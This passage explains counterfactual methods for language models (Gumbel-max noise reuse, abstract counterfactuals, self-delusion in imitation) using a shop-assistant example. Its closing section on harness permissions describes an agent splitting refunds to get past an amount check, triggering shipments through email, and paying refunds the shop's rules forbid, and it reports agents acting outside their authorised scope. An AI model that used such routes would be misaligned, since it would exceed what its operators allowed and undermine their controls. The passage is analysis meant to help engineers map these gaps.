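| 0.6 and 0.4 (original) | −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.30 = −0.06 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | A |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.92 + 0.30 = −0.62 | −0.51 + 0.50 = −0.01 | B |

If a change makes A relatively more likely than it was, A stays the choice. Chatzi and colleagues call this *counterfactual stability*.

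What the assistant would have written depends on the sampler as well as the network's probabilities. Another sampler might divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token and each as long as that token's probability, then take the token whose segment contains a random point. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for A, B and C, the point 0.25 falls in B. If the probabilities change to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the same point falls in A. Gumbel-max would have kept B, because A and B have grown by the same factor and C has shrunk. Both samplers produce the right probabilities, so we can't use ordinary output to find out which one gives the true counterfactual, however much we collect. If the assistant uses one of them, that sampler gives the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on which sampler the engineer chooses.

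Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two models with about eight billion parameters each. In one example, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and kept the noise the same. The new story matched the old one for several sentences and then turned into a happy reunion with a lost love. With new noise, the story departed from the original after a few words.

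They also took replies to 2,000 questions and twice replaced a random token in each. The rest of the reply stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew it again. In another test, a model made up census records. The median income was the same for men and women, but changing the sex in individual records showed a difference. Income usually stayed the same or fell when they changed a man to a woman, and stayed the same or rose when they changed a woman to a man.

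The method stores the noise by position in the text. If the changed reply needs one extra token early on, each later token is chosen using the noise that the original reply used for the token after it. So even though the noise at each position stays fixed, it may not affect the same word choices in the new sentence.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, ask what a given text would have looked like if a different model had written it. They change the model's weights or activations and keep the prompt and the random noise used in sampling. Since nobody usually records the noise, they sample noise values that would have made the original model write that text.

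They applied this to GPT2-XL after another method had edited it to place the Louvre in Rome. Continuations of Wikipedia sentences changed by 10 to 15%, although the edit should have left unrelated sentences alone. Among 75 sentences about the Louvre, 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome, and many also changed other details. A small difference in wording alters the probabilities of everything after it, so changes build up over a text.

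### Keeping the meaning instead

Fixed noise can also give a plainly wrong answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and chooses from a numbered list. It picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose it had instead met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. A method that works on tokens treats the choice of "2" as evidence that the agent would choose "2" again, so it predicts that this cautious agent would have faced the lion.

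Pona and colleagues give each action a label for its meaning, here "cautious" or "courageous", which depends on both the action and the situation. Their method has three steps:

1. Treat the path from the situation to the label as one random draw, and infer what the noise in that draw must have been, given that the agent was cautious with the bear.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely each label is in the new situation.
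3. Turn the labels back into actions. Within each label, the actions keep the relative probabilities that the model gives them in the new situation.

We compare the two methods using invented numbers and Gumbel noise in both. With the bear, the model gives 0.4 to option 1 (face it), 0.4 to option 2 (hide) and 0.2 to option 3 (run), so the probability of caution (hiding or running) is 0.6. With the lion, the model gives the probabilities in the third column.

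| Option | With the lion | No past choice taken into account | Token method | Meaning method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cautious | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Face the lion | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Cautious | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

For the last column, caution has a probability of 0.5 with the lion, down from 0.6 with the bear, so the same noise makes the agent cautious again with probability 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Options 1 and 3 split this 0.83 in the ratio 0.2 to 0.3.

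Pona and colleagues first tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which choices are labelled by whether they lead to physical harm, dishonesty and so on. They give only selected examples from these games. For larger tests, they used GPT2-XL and a smaller Llama model. In one test, they had GPT2-XL complete 250 short biographies, then altered its activations to shift the text from men to women and counted how often the most likely profession changed. In the other test, they replaced the last token of a prompt and counted how often the most likely emotion in the continuation changed.

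| Test | Model | Label changed: meaning method | Label changed: token method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profession | GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion | GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion | Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 37% |

Classifiers trained on human annotations produced the labels in this table. When another language model created the labels, the meaning method still did better, but with Llama the label changed in 41% of cases with the meaning method, compared with 67% for tokens.

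We should expect a low rate of change, since the method is designed to preserve the label. The results show that it does this, but not that the agent would have acted that way. For example, an agent might hide from bears because it has read about them, but not from a lion. Comparing pronouns is a more useful check. The altered biographies used male and female pronouns about as often under both methods, so preserving the profession did not undo the researchers' change. The method also needs many samples from the model, and someone must choose labels that are neither too broad nor too fine. If the labels are professions, the person's age can still change.

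The methods answer different questions because they hold different things fixed.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the model again | One token | The weights and the earlier text |
| Chatzi and colleagues | One token | The weights, the earlier text and the recorded noise |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | The weights or activations | The prompt and the noise inferred from the text |
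| Pona and colleagues | The prompt, weights or activations | The noise inferred from the action's meaning |

The shop would use the second method to find out how much of the reply depended on the word "Sorry". It would need the last method to find out whether an assistant that refused this customer would also have refused one with a sadder story.

### When its own words count as evidence

The assistant faces a related problem as it writes, because its own earlier words become part of the text it works from. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that don't include what the expert knew. In every recording, the opened box contains the prize.

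Now the model has to open a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and draws box 1. Before it looks inside, it could predict the result in two ways:

P(prize | opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The first treats the choice as evidence, as if an informed expert had made it. The "do" in the second marks an *intervention*, an action that its usual causes did not produce. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice didn't, so the second answer is correct. Ortega and colleagues call the first a *self-delusion*.

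A delusion can persist despite evidence against it, as the paper's second example shows. A gambler has five slot-machine arms, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. From these numbers we can calculate the probability the model then assigns to arm 3 being the best.

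| | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the pull, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After winning nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the first column, arm 3 looks better just after failing than it did at the start. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. Two of the three runs that treated pulls as evidence settled mostly on a wrong arm. All three runs that didn't treat pulls as evidence were pulling the best arm nearly every time by the end.

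Language models learn mostly from text by people who knew things the text doesn't state. A shop employee who writes "Your parcel arrived on Tuesday" has usually checked. If an assistant writes the same sentence without looking up the order, it may continue as though somebody had checked. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the conversation contains the relevant facts, and large when the conversation is vague and the model can't gather more information. In this example, the assistant can fix the problem by looking up the order. It can properly treat the result as evidence because the result comes from outside the model.

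They also propose a training method that avoids the delusion. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what she would have done in the situation the model has reached. The model's score depends on the probability it had given to her action. This method requires an expert to be available during training, and they argue that recordings alone aren't enough in general. Reinforcement learning with methods such as GSPO does train a model on its own replies. A confident guess that turns out wrong lowers the score, so this training should weaken the habit, at least where the checker can detect the mistake.

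Meulemans and colleagues later took nearly the opposite view. The agents they described in 2025 deliberately treat their own actions as evidence, which is why they cooperate with an exact copy of themselves. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A copy runs the same program as the agent, so their moves have a common cause, but nothing connects the model's random choice of a box with the prize's location. An agent therefore has to know what its action depends on before it can decide whether to learn from it, and the recordings of the expert don't contain that information.

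### What the harness permits

A tool call is just text until the harness acts on it. Suppose the shop's harness accepts refunds of up to $50. If the model writes a call for $80, the harness returns an error and doesn't issue the refund. So the model has the option to write that call, but not to refund $80 with it. A permitted call can also fail, for example because the payment service is down. "Refund $30" then fails Schwarz's Ability condition, even though the harness allows it.

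A system may also be able to cause effects well beyond the calls on that list. Two $40 refunds each pass the check but together pay out $80. If the assistant can send emails, and the warehouse's software ships a replacement whenever an email mentions a damaged parcel, the assistant can have goods shipped without a shipping tool. So a list can include every permitted call and still leave out much of what the assistant can bring about, in which case it fails Cover as a list of effects. To list the missing effects, an engineer has to examine sequences of calls and find out what other programs and people do with the results.

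What a system is authorised to do is a third matter, which depends on the instructions people have given it. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. The shop's assistant could do the same with a single call that the harness permits. The order is too old for a refund under the shop's rules, but the harness checks only the amount, so it would pay the $30. If the harness also checked the date, the assistant could still promise the customer her money, but it couldn't pay her with that call.
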